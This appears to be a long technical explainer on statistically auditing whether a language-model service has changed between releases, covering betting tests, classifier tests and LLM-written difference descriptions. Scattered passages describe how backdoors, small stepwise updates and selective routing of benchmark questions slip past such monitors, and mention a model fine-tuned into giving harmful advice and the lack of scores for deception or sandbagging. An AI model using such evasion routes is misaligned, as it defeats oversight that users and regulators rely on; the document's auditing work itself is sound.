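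Having people mark mostly the prompts on which the judge is unsure took 9.5 times as many marks on MMLU-Pro as Zhou and colleagues' method. Prompts on which the judge is confident are then rarely chosen, so each one has to be weighted heavily when it is. If the judge is wrong on one of them, the loss could wipe out the auditor's wealth. The auditor can guard against this only by making very small bets, so wealth grows slowly even if the judge is never wrong on such a prompt.

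*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that two identical answers to the same prompt are either both right or both wrong. If two versions disagree on only 1% of prompts, their accuracy can't differ by more than one percentage point, even if nobody has marked the answers. In replays of more than 14,000 audits, 56% of the harmless updates passed without any human marking. This works for classification and multiple choice, but not for essays or advice, where two replies are almost never identical and someone has to judge them. Sampling noise also makes the same model's answers vary between runs, so fewer updates would pass without marking.

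False alarms can pile up across releases as well as within one audit. Balachandran spreads a single error budget over an unlimited series of updates. One simple way to do this is to allow a 2.5% false alarm rate for the first update and halve the rate for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The wealth threshold then doubles with each release, but if wealth grows by a factor of 1.1 per prompt, each release needs only about seven more prompts than the last.

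Small tolerated losses can add up too. If an auditor allows a fall of two points and compares each release with the one before, ten releases could lower accuracy by 20 points without an alarm. *TAME* (2026) studies this in systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that pass a test. Comparing each candidate with the current version protected the system's abilities only when the tolerance was zero. Comparing with the starting version worked better, and with a tolerance of up to 0.05, an ability fell more than 0.2 below its starting level in about 1% of runs or fewer. An outside auditor should therefore keep comparing new releases with the version that passed the original audit, using saved replies once that version is retired.

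Who should set the tolerance depends on who is responsible for the harm. Richter and colleagues describe a company that wants to be alerted only to drastic side effects while it develops a model, and a regulator that has certified a model and may want to allow no change at all. A provider has an obvious reason to set a generous tolerance for its own external audit, so the regulator or the customer should set it instead. The guarantee also assumes that nobody adjusts the tolerance to suit the results.

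### What the behaviour score leaves out

The auditor has to name the behaviour in advance. A test of toxicity won't detect worse medical advice unless that advice is also toxic. Richter and colleagues can feed several scores into the network at once, but their test then has one tolerance for all of them. Setting a separate tolerance for each behaviour requires separate tests, with a correction for the number of behaviours. Nobody yet has a dependable way to score some of the most important behaviours, such as deception or deliberate underperformance, from a prompt and its reply.

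Random errors in the score mostly delay detection. When Richter and colleagues added noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually detected the altered models as often as before. A score that measures the wrong thing is a more serious problem. If a toxicity score actually measures swearing, a newer version that quotes more rap lyrics will set off the alarm. The alarm would be statistically correct, because the scores did change, but the auditor would be wrong to report that the model had become more hostile. An update to the scoring model can have the same effect if the auditor compares scores from before and after the update.

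Richter and colleagues also say that their test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, and a tolerance makes these even harder to find. If behaviour changes on 1 prompt in 10,000, the change adds less than 0.0001 to the neural net distance, however terrible the new replies are. That is well within a tolerance of 0.0038, so sending more random prompts would not make the test flag it.

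### When the change has not happened yet

An auditor who watches a service for unannounced changes may have to wait months for one. A single record of bets is slow to detect such a late change, because wealth tends to shrink while the auditor bets on a change that hasn't happened yet. If wealth started at 1 and shrank by 1% per prompt for 300 prompts, it would fall to about 0.05. If it then grew by a factor of 1.1 per prompt after the change, the alarm would take 64 prompts instead of 32.

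In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) therefore start a new bet with one unit of wealth at every observation, and raise an alarm when the bets' combined wealth crosses a threshold. However late the change comes, some bets will have started shortly before it and lost almost nothing.

The guarantee is different, because an auditor who keeps putting in money will eventually cross any threshold by chance. With a threshold of 20, false alarms are guaranteed only to be at least 20 observations apart on average, which is useless for a monitor. To limit false alarms to an average of one per 10,000 observations, the threshold has to be 10,000. This higher threshold need not delay detection much. If every bet grew by a factor of 1.1 per prompt after the change, the combined wealth would reach 10,000 after 72 prompts.

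The method also works without new replies from the older version, which helps once a provider has retired that model. It compares each new text with a set of texts saved before the change. The false alarm guarantee is then only approximate, because a small saved set represents the old behaviour imprecisely, but in experiments as few as 30 saved texts kept false alarms under control.

The auditor also doesn't have to name the behaviour at the start. In one version of the method, a language model reads the texts so far and proposes yes-or-no questions whose answers seem to be changing, and the monitor bets on those. Adapting the bets in this way is legitimate because each bet uses only earlier texts, which is also why Richter's network can keep learning. In a stream of restaurant reviews where mentions of ambience rose from 52% to 88%, the monitor found the right question and was only slightly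 slower to detect the change than a monitor given its direction.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on a known model update to an AI scribe, software that drafts doctors' notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. All the monitors that adapted their bets detected the update much faster than those that watched for a fixed kind of change. The questions the language model proposed suggested that doctors were restructuring and cutting the drafts less, which matched reports from the hospital's rheumatologists. However, the fastest monitors in this test used embeddings and gave no such explanation. Zhou and colleagues caution that a language model may pick out something that merely accompanies the real cause.

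After an alarm, the saved replies no longer describe the service's behaviour. Xie recommends suspending any guarantees based on the old behaviour and rebuilding them for the new one. In the meantime, people can review the outputs or the affected feature can be temporarily halted. An outside auditor can't halt the feature, but can collect new reference replies and reset the wealth to zero, adding a new stake at each observation.

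## What can a classifier trained to tell the versions apart reveal?

An MMD test needs a kernel and Richter's betting test needs a behaviour score, and the auditor has to choose both. A classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones, can work out for itself what separates two sets of replies. If it can then tell which version wrote a reply it has never seen, and does so more often than guessing would, the versions differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the statistics of this approach, the classifier two-sample test. For a version pair it runs as follows:

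1. Send the same prompts to both versions, and label each reply "older" or "newer".
2. Divide the prompts at random into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the replies to the training prompts.
4. Run it on the replies to the test prompts and record its accuracy, the share it labels correctly.
5. Work out how often guessing would do as well.

### From accuracy to a p-value

If the two versions are the same, nothing the classifier learned in training helps it tell them apart, so its accuracy on n test replies varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). For 1,000 replies that is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. (The cut-off is 1.645 standard deviations instead of 1.96 because only accuracy above 50% counts as evidence.) The auditor can also get the p-value from a permutation test, as *E-Valuating Classifier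 Two-Sample Tests* (2022) does.

*Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) warns against confusing accuracy with a p-value. A classifier that labels 12 of 20 replies correctly has an accuracy of 60%, but guessing does at least that well a quarter of the time. An accuracy of 53% on 10,000 replies is lower, but it is six standard deviations above chance.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the test's power. Reaching 80% power at a 5% false alarm rate takes roughly (1.24/ε)² held-out samples, where ε is the amount by which the classifier's true accuracy exceeds one half.

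| True accuracy | Test replies needed, both versions together |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 620 |
| 52% | about 3,900 |

The auditor needs training replies in addition to these. If the total number of replies is fixed, using more for training makes the classifier more accurate but leaves fewer for the test. A simple classifier needs fewer training replies but misses complicated patterns. Cross-validation eases this problem. The auditor splits the prompts into, say, five parts and trains five classifiers, testing each on the part left out of its training. Every reply is then used for testing once, although the formula for the standard deviation becomes approximate.

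*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) proves that the classifier test is almost a special case of MMD, with a kernel derived from the trained classifier.

### Accuracy as a distance

Accuracy also gives a measure of how far apart the versions are. The best possible classifier assigns each reply to whichever version is more likely to write it. If half the replies come from each version, its accuracy is

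½ × Σ max(P(y), Q(y)) = (1 + TV) / 2

where TV is the total variation distance that B3IT also uses, ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|. The two sides are equal because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half their difference, and because P and Q each add up to one.

Suppose the older version refuses 20% of the time and the newer one 60%, and the classifier's only input is whether a reply is a refusal. Its best rule is to label every refusal "newer" and everything else "older". This rule correctly labels 60% of the newer replies and 80% of the older ones, or 70% overall if each version supplies the same number of replies. This matches the formula for the best possible accuracy, (1 + total variation distance)/2, because the distance here is 0.4.

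A real classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, but it can't be more accurate, except by luck on a small test set. Its true accuracy therefore sets a minimum for the distance but no maximum. An accuracy of 55% means the distance is at least 0.10, and 96.8% means it is at least 0.936. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) notes that the estimate is biased for this reason, and an accuracy of 50% may only mean that the classifier was poor.

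### How recognisable are models, and successive releases?

The best-known measurements come from Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They collected 11,000 replies from each model to the same prompts, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. For the classifier, they took a language model adapted to produce embeddings and fine-tuned it to identify which model produced a reply, given the first 512 tokens.

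| Models to tell apart | Guessing | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 | 20% | 97.1% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 25% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | 50% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 72B | 50% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B before and after training to follow instructions | 50% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B under two sampling methods | 50% | 50.0% to 59.6% |

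The last row shows that a classifier can miss a large difference in temperature that MMD almost always detects. MMD detects it because replies to the same prompt resemble one another more at a low temperature. A classifier that takes one reply at a time can't measure that resemblance.

None of these comparisons involves two successive releases of one model. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three such pairs, using only 799 prompts with one reply from each version and five-fold cross-validation split by prompt. Its basic classifier was logistic regression, which scores each reply by a weighted sum of its features.

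| Version pair | All features combined | Embedding only | Embedding minus the prompt's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and its 0731 snapshot | 66.7% | 60.5% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 59.7% | 73.3% |
| Mistral Small 2501 and Mistral Small 3.2 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 98.8% |

All three pairs differ far beyond chance, but by very different amounts. Measured with the combined features, the distance is at least 0.33 between the DeepSeek versions and at least 0.89 between the Mistral versions.

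For the last column, Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the candidates' replies to a prompt and subtracted that average from each. This removes what the replies share because they answer the same question. They treat the subtraction as a diagnostic, since someone tracing a text of unknown origin has no second reply to compare it with. An auditor comparing two versions has both replies and should probably use the subtraction. With two versions, it leaves only the difference between the replies, so the classifier in effect decides which of the pair is newer. It usually gets both right or both wrong, so n in the formula should be the number of prompts. For 799 prompts, the 5% cut-off is an accuracy of about 52.9%.

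A classifier trained on one release is much less accurate on later ones, so an auditor has to train a new classifier for every version pair. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained the classifier from *Idiosyncrasies* to identify a text's model family, using the oldest of four releases in each of five families. It scored 99.6% on new texts from those releases, 72.0% on texts from the three later releases, and 65.3% when the kind of text changed too.

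Very small changes can escape detection even when they add up. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics with LoRA, then applied the resulting change at seven strengths from 5% to 100%. A word-based classifier distinguished the altered models from the original 60% of the time on average, but distinguished each strength from the one before it only 51.5% of the time. A provider that updates a model in small steps could therefore pass every comparison with the previous version. Comparisons with an old baseline matter here as much as they do for tolerances.

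### The prompts decide how much there is to find

The classifier can only use differences that the prompts bring out. In a test by Modarres and colleagues, a classifier choosing among eight models from different families was right 95% of the time when the prompts asked for advice and 36% of the time when they asked for a passage to be rewritten. A rewriting task supplies most of the words, so a model's habits have little effect on the output.

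In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) found something similar when they had models from four companies polish 2,000 scientific abstracts. The classifiers from *Idiosyncrasies* were around 80% to 90% accurate at telling two models apart and about 60% accurate with four. The newest models were generally harder to separate than older ones, which Geng and colleagues suggest may mean that models are becoming more alike. But the newer models' versions also shared more words with the original abstracts, so they may be harder to separate partly because they edit less.

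An auditor should therefore use open-ended prompts to detect whether a model has changed at all, but has to use translation or summarising prompts, and collect more replies, to find out whether a product for that task has changed.

### Reading the classifier

Unlike most two-sample tests, a classifier can point the auditor to particular replies to read after a rejection. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest starting with the test replies it labelled correctly with the most confidence, because the two distributions differ most there. Confident mistakes are also worth reading. If the newer version seems to open with a summary, for example, an older reply that the classifier mistook for a newer one may show that the older version sometimes did so too.

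The weights of a simple classifier show which words help distinguish one model from another. Sun and colleagues trained a logistic regression on single words and word pairs, scaled by TF-IDF, a formula that reduces the influence of words found in most replies. It correctly identified which of five chat models wrote a reply 85.5% of the time. The terms with the largest weights included "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. Word use also changes between releases. Geng and colleagues report that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate", once considered typical of ChatGPT.

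These words are only leads. Logistic regression splits the weight among words that often occur together, so a word can have a small weight even though its use changed a lot. The auditor should count each candidate phrase in both versions' test replies and compare the two rates in the usual way.

Another approach is to change what the classifier sees and train it again. Sun and colleagues did this with the five chat models:

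| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full replies | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

A classifier trained on formatting alone reaches 73% accuracy, but removing formatting and punctuation from the full text lowers accuracy by only two points, as the words also carry plenty of information. So a small drop in accuracy after the auditor strips out the formatting doesn't show that the formatting is unchanged. To test whether a feature differs, the auditor can train a classifier on that feature alone, because removing it tests only whether anything else differs. The result for translations suggests that the models also differ in what they include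 and in what order, since little of their English wording can survive a translation into Chinese.

The auditor can also put the restriction in the prompt. In tests by Sun and colleagues on four open-weight models, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the prompt asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when it asked for plain text without formatting. Neither length nor layout therefore fully explains the accuracy, although these tests measure behaviour under different prompts from the originals.

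Such editing leaves much less to distinguish close releases. Modarres and colleagues cut the beginning and end off each Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B reply, then removed all formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy fell from 63.8% to 58.9%. When another model paraphrased the replies first, accuracy fell to 55.4%, still above the cut-off of about 52%.

### Accidental clues and leaks

A classifier will use any clue, including ones that have nothing to do with the model. If one API adds a space at the start of each reply, or the auditor allowed one version longer replies than the other, accuracy can reach 100% even if the model hasn't changed. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that one of the strongest clues to the Japanese model Sarashina2 was the string "XXXX". This string often masks email addresses and telephone numbers, and is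 probably a trace of how the model's developer cleaned the training data.

If the auditor has saved replies from a retired version and sends different prompts to the new one, the classifier can learn which topics belong to which version and score well even if the model is the same. Sending both versions the same prompts prevents this, but the auditor still has to keep all the replies to a prompt on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the classifier can memorise how each version answered a particular prompt. If the versions differ on that prompt, the measured accuracy will be higher than the accuracy on new prompts. If they don't differ, accuracy can fall below 50%, because when a prompt's older reply is in the training set and its newer reply is in the test set, a classifier that recognises the topic will wrongly label the newer reply as older. Accuracy well below 50% is therefore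 a sign of a faulty split.

Near-identical prompts cause the same problem as repeated ones, so the auditor should remove them first. Suzuki and colleagues did this by comparing embeddings, which removed only about 0.1% of their data. A same-model comparison catches many of the remaining faults. The auditor trains the classifier to separate two batches of replies from the older version, collected on different days, and its accuracy should be about 50%.

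### How many replies does it take?

The *Idiosyncrasies* classifier kept improving until it had about 10,000 training replies per model. At that size, comparing two versions takes 22,000 replies including the test set, 44 times as many as Gao and colleagues used in their MMD audits. Modarres and colleagues show that 1,600 replies can be enough to tell two releases apart. Their small neural network did no better overall than logistic regression, which suggests starting with logistic regression when replies are scarce.

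One-word answers reduce the cost much further. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer to 96 prompts such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet", with eight answers per prompt from most models. Its classifier uses those counts to pick the model most likely to have given a new set of answers. With one answer to each of 40 prompts, it identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for random guessing. Anyone can check a result by hand. For example, if most models answer "lavender" and one keeps answering "petrichor", then "petrichor" is evidence for that model.

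Parikh then tested 96 endpoints of open-weight models for $7.20. Of these, 92 were closest to the model they were advertised as serving. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick gave answers like Gemma 4's, including naming itself as Gemma 4, and its billed token counts matched Gemma 4's. A permutation test still flagged 18 of the 92 as different from other providers' copies of the same model. One cause was that only some copies had reasoning switched on. Adding a system prompt lowered Parikh's accuracy by 6 to 16 points, so a change in hidden instructions can look like a change of model here too.

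### Where the classifier finds nothing

Cai and colleagues tested the *Idiosyncrasies* method on the harder task of telling each of four open-weight models from its own 8-bit copies. They used 10,000 training replies and 1,000 test replies per version, two 8-bit formats and four kinds of classifier. The 32 accuracies ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%. With 2,000 test replies per comparison, the cut-off for significance is 51.8%, so none of the accuracies was significantly above chance.

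The likely reason is that quantization shifts many token probabilities slightly, in directions that probably vary from prompt to prompt. A classifier tested on new prompts can only use differences that carry over from the prompts it was trained on. MMD compares replies to the same prompt, so the differences don't need to be consistent across prompts. That may be why it detected some quantized copies in Gao and colleagues' tests, though it mostly failed on the smaller models in Cai and colleagues' tests.

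Their comparison covered several other methods, and none was reliable against quantization:

- **Asking the model what it is.** Models named their family and developer, but were right about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling them that they were LLaMA made many of them say so.
- **Benchmarks.** Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the copy scored higher than the original, by 33.2% to 29.6%.
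- **Exact matching at temperature zero.** For 100 prompts, replies from API services never fully matched those from a local copy of the same model.
- **Token probabilities.** These gave the strongest signal, but they varied with hardware and software.

A provider trying to avoid detection could weaken these methods further. It could recognise benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model, or use the cheaper copy for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a larger model's replies with those of its 8-bit copy, the MMD test flagged a difference no more often than it would by chance. They conclude that the strongest evidence would come from secure hardware that certifies which model is running. In their trial, this hardware reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load, but providers would have to agree to install it.

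### High accuracy and an important change

Suzuki and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a detectable difference can be unimportant. They trained three one-billion-parameter models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training texts. The three models had nearly identical benchmark scores, but a classifier identified which model had written a text 46.1% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. When only the starting weights differed, its accuracy was 39.9%, about 14 standard deviations above chance on 10,000 test texts. So if a company retrained a model from scratch without meaning to change anything, a large enough test could still distinguish the new version from the old one.

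These accuracies are modest, and Suzuki and colleagues used up to a million training texts per model to reach them. But fine-tuning can make two copies of the same model very easy to tell apart. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of the Qwen2.5 7B base model on replies written by Llama and another on replies to the same prompts written by Gemma, and their classifier told the two apart 98.9% of the time. Each copy had picked up the style of the replies it was trained on. Conversely, training Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues reduced the accuracy of telling those two models apart from 96.5% to 59.8%, although their base models were still different.

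Many tiny differences can also add up to high accuracy, as *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances* points out for data with many dimensions. If 400 independent habits of wording each appeared in 50% of the older version's replies and 55% of the newer one's, a classifier using only one of them would be right at most 52.5% of the time. A classifier using all 400 would be right about 84% of the time, even though a reader might not notice any difference.

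Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much a change matters, because it depends on how often and how visibly the versions differ, not on the harm the change does. If a new version opens every reply with "Certainly!", a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate. If the new version instead gives lethal medical advice on 1 prompt in 10,000 and is otherwise unchanged, the classifier can reach 50.005% at best. To judge whether a change matters, the auditor has to identify it, either by reading the words that best distinguish the versions and the replies the classifier labelled most confidently, or by giving the replies to a language model and asking it to describe the difference.

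## How does a language model describe what changed?

The simplest approach is to give a language model some replies from each version and ask how they differ. The model will nearly always produce an answer, but the difference it describes may be a coincidence in the few replies it read. Researchers therefore have a language model propose sentences stating what one version does more than the other, then count how often each sentence holds on a larger set of replies.

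### Proposing and checking

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) built an early system that uses a language model to describe how any two collections of text differ. The model, GPT-3, could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so they gave it five texts from each collection and had it complete a sentence beginning "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". To make better use of so few examples, they also trained a classifier to tell the collections apart and drew some of the examples from the texts it labelled most confidently. They used 30 sets of examples and generated two completions for each, which gave 60 candidate sentences.

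A second model then tested every candidate on 400 random pairs, each with one text from each collection. For the candidate "is more positive", for instance, it judged whether the first text was more positive than the second, then judged again with the texts swapped. The system kept the five candidates for which the second model most often chose the right text.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on 54 collections that people had sorted into two classes and described. They counted a success if one of the five sentences meant the same or nearly the same as a human description. A mid-sized GPT-3 succeeded 7% of the time without the checking step and 31% of the time with it. Training the model for the task raised this to 61%, and a larger model reached 76%.

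*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to pairs of language models answering the same prompts. It describes each difference as a scale, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads five prompts at a time, with both models' replies, and proposes scales. Two cheaper models then judge which reply is higher on each scale, over a larger set of prompts. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The system drops a scale if the judges barely agree on it or if it hardly separates the models.

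To find differences that its scales miss, VibeCheck then trains a simple classifier to identify the models from their scores. It collects the pairs of replies that the classifier gets wrong and prompts GPT-4o for new scales on which those pairs differ. Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on real users' prompts. After one round, the classifier identified the models 69% of the time, compared with 72% using a ready-made list of ten common scales. After three rounds, it reached 80%. Llama joked more, commented less on ethics, and used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often.

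VibeCheck has missed differences that matter for an audit. In one test, it compared ChatGPT's answers with people's answers to the same questions, as 200 human readers had already done. It recovered most of the readers' ten observations but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that it sticks strictly to the question. Dunlap and colleagues suspect it missed these because GPT-4o shares the same weaknesses. If so, an auditor should avoid using a model to describe changes in its own relatives.

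A large gap in correctness can also hide other differences between the models. When Dunlap and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, they kept only the problems that both models had solved, so that the descriptions would cover how the models explain their answers. An auditor can do the same with any task that has right answers.

Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that the cheap judges are often wrong and that rerunning VibeCheck can produce different scales. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, also object that VibeCheck's findings lack rigorous statistical validation, which their own method adds.

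### A pipeline for two versions

Kempf and colleagues built their method on VibeCheck, but it reads far more replies before it writes any descriptions. It works as follows:

1. Send both versions the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and keep one reply from each version, up to 1,024 tokens long.
2. Show a language model one prompt and its two replies. Have it list the ways they differ and say which version shows each property more strongly. Repeat for every prompt.
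3. Replace the versions' names in these lists with a neutral placeholder, turn each listed difference into an embedding, and let a clustering algorithm group the similar ones.
4. Have the language model summarise each cluster in one sentence that is specific enough to test, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
5. Restore the names, and attribute the sentence to the version that most of the cluster's differences named. Drop the cluster if that version accounts for less than 65% of them.
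6. Have an LLM judge test each sentence on the same 1,000 prompts, and discard any that it contradicts. Then test the rest on 500 held-out prompts.

The placeholder in step 3 guards against sampling noise, which puts many accidental differences into the lists. Suppose the older version happened to be wordier on 50 prompts and the newer one on another 50. If the lists named the versions, these differences could form two clusters, each of which would look like a consistent change. Because the placeholder replaces the names, they form one cluster split evenly between the two versions, which step 5 removes.

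The 65% rule works much better for large clusters than for small ones. If the differences in a cluster were noise, each would be equally likely to point to either version. A cluster of 100 would then pass the rule about 0.4% of the time, but a cluster of 20 would pass about 26% of the time. The held-out prompts are meant to catch descriptions that passed by chance.

In step 6, the judge receives the prompt, the two replies in random order, and up to ten one-sentence descriptions. For each description, it answers "first reply", "second reply" or "neither". It is not told which version the description is supposed to fit, so it can't simply agree. Testing about 40 descriptions takes up to 6,000 judge calls (four for each of 1,500 prompts), compared with 1,000 calls to list the differences. An auditor on a small budget therefore saves most by dropping weak or duplicate descriptions before the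 test.

### Frequency and accuracy

Suppose the auditor tests a description on n held-out prompts. Let R be the number of prompts on which the judge picks the version that the description names, and W the number on which it picks the other version. On the rest, it picks neither. Kempf and colleagues define

frequency = (R + W) / n

accuracy = R / (R + W)

Frequency measures how often the described behaviour separates the two replies. Accuracy measures how often, in those cases, the description matches the right version. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

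It is tempting to combine the two into one score, the share of prompts where the description is right minus the share where it is wrong:

(R − W) / n = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

VibeCheck uses this score to decide whether a scale separates two models, but very different descriptions can get the same score. Suppose one description applies to 50 of 500 prompts and is right on all of them (10% frequency, 100% accuracy), while another applies to all 500 and is right on 275 (100% frequency, 55% accuracy). Both score 0.1. An auditor might want to investigate the first at once, because it is a rare but dependable change. The second is a slight tendency, and a user could predict almost nothing about any single reply from it.

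### Comparing features in a reader model

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, find candidate differences without asking a language model to compare replies. They rely on what happens inside a model while it reads. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, x, which is hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite this list as a much longer one, a, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original from it:

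a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, σ is a fixed non-linear function, and training sets the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises non-zero entries. Since only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to stand for one recognisable concept, such as a mention of dogs. Researchers call these entries features. A language model labels each feature by comparing ten texts that activate it with ten that don't.

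The model that reads the text can be different from the one under audit. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with an existing autoencoder of 65,536 features, and gave it replies from other models. An auditor can therefore use the method on closed models, without access to their weights. By contrast, *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on data that includes the probabilities both audited models assign to a text, which few closed services provide.

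For each reply, the method records which features were active on at least one token. It then calculates the share of each version's replies that activated each feature, and keeps the 200 features whose shares differ most between versions. A language model relabels these features and condenses the labels into at most ten sentences. A judge then checks each reply separately for the described property.

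Jiang and colleagues applied the method to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. With each generation, more replies acknowledged trade-offs or objections, and from GPT-4.1 onwards the models began to offer personalised follow-ups. The researchers also paired features of the prompts with features of the replies to look for changes that appear only on certain kinds of prompt. One pair suggested that newer models increasingly portray objects as alive when asked to play a character. The researchers had picked this pair from about 70, largely because it interested them, so the pattern could have been due to chance. To check, they wrote 185 new role-play prompts. The trend held, and GPT-5 portrayed objects as alive almost every time.

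A confirmed difference can still have an uninteresting cause. Garbled characters appeared in GPT-OSS-120B's replies 35 percentage points more often than in those of any other model compared. The judge was right that the characters were there, but a fault in serving or saving the text, rather than the model itself, could have produced them.

Jiang and colleagues report that their method uses two to eight times fewer tokens than having a language model compare the replies, but an auditor with one version pair should expect the lower end of that range. Their method used 0.7 million tokens to compare two related models, against 1.3 to 1.7 million for the two language-model methods, and 3.5 million to compare one model with nine others, against 25 to 28 million. These figures cover only writing the descriptions. Both approaches also need a judge to test the descriptions, so the proportional saving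 on a whole audit is smaller. The saving grows when the auditor follows a service through many releases, because the auditor can store the features of old replies and compare them with every later version.

Neither approach was clearly better in tests where the researchers knew the answer. On replies that one model had written in 13 different tones, the top features matched the true tone with an average score of 0.80 out of 1, and GPT-5 scored 0.78 when simply asked to describe the difference. On film descriptions sorted by genre, GPT-5 scored 0.90 and the top features scored 0.75.

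The method can describe only what its features capture. Labels were available for 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire, the company that released the autoencoder, had removed many harmful features. An auditor checking for dangerous behaviour would want those features most. The service that ran the reader model accepted no more than 2,048 tokens at a time, which rules out long replies.

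### A model trained on risky financial advice

Kempf and colleagues compared their language-model method with a modified version of this feature method. They gave the reader model the prompt as well as the reply, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?" They also asked for 40 descriptions instead of ten.

Their first test used a model organism, which is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known behaviour. It was a copy of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, a kind of training that can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The language-model method produced these descriptions of the fine-tuned copy, among others (the last column applies the formula for the combined score):

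| Described difference | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter replies | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |
| Makes up facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 |
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |

An auditor who ranked these by the combined score would put the harmful advice last. Its frequency is low, presumably because few ordinary prompts give a model much chance to offer dangerous advice. The perfect accuracy is also based on only 17 of the 500 held-out prompts. A description with a true accuracy of 84% would still be right on all 17 in about one audit in 20.

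The feature method also found the harmful advice, but described it as advice that is counter-intuitive, potentially harmful or against common best practice, and often oversimplified or overconfident. This description had a frequency of 17.2% and an accuracy of 96.5%. The frequency was five times the earlier description's 3.4% on the same model and held-out prompts, probably because the new wording covers more kinds of bad advice. An auditor should therefore not report 3.4% as the rate of harmful advice, because it is only the rate at which one judge applied one description.

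The fine-tuned copy's replies averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. Only the language-model method reported the difference. The feature method probably missed it because a feature responds to a concept at a particular token, and no single token shows how long the whole reply is. The feature method can sometimes detect length indirectly. On a fine-tuned copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B, it reported shorter answers in a description that also mentioned the end-of-reply marker.

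A large difference in length could also distort the feature counts. A feature counts as present if it is active anywhere in the reply, so a reply seven times as long has many more chances to activate it. Many concepts could then seem rarer in the newer version only because its replies are shorter. Counting words before running either method is easy and would have revealed this difference. If the lengths differ a lot, repeating the comparison on pairs of similar length would help show which other differences remain.

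### Two releases of Gemini

The fine-tuned Qwen model differs from its original far more than most successive releases differ from each other. Comparing the two Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite releases mentioned earlier is a more realistic test, since nobody had planted differences between them.

The two methods described the same changes at different levels:

| Change in the newer version | Language-model method | Feature method |
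|---|---|---|
| Tables | Uses tables to organise information (frequency 11.4%, accuracy 96.5%) | Uses more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that draw a table (9.2%, 95.7%) |
| Structure | Uses clear formatting, headings and distinct sections (87.4%, 70.0%) | Uses more section headers and lists (72.4%, 78.7%) |
| Mathematics | Only implied, in descriptions of the older version as lacking advanced formatting | Uses more mathematical symbols, units and technical formatting (18.8%, 78.7%) |

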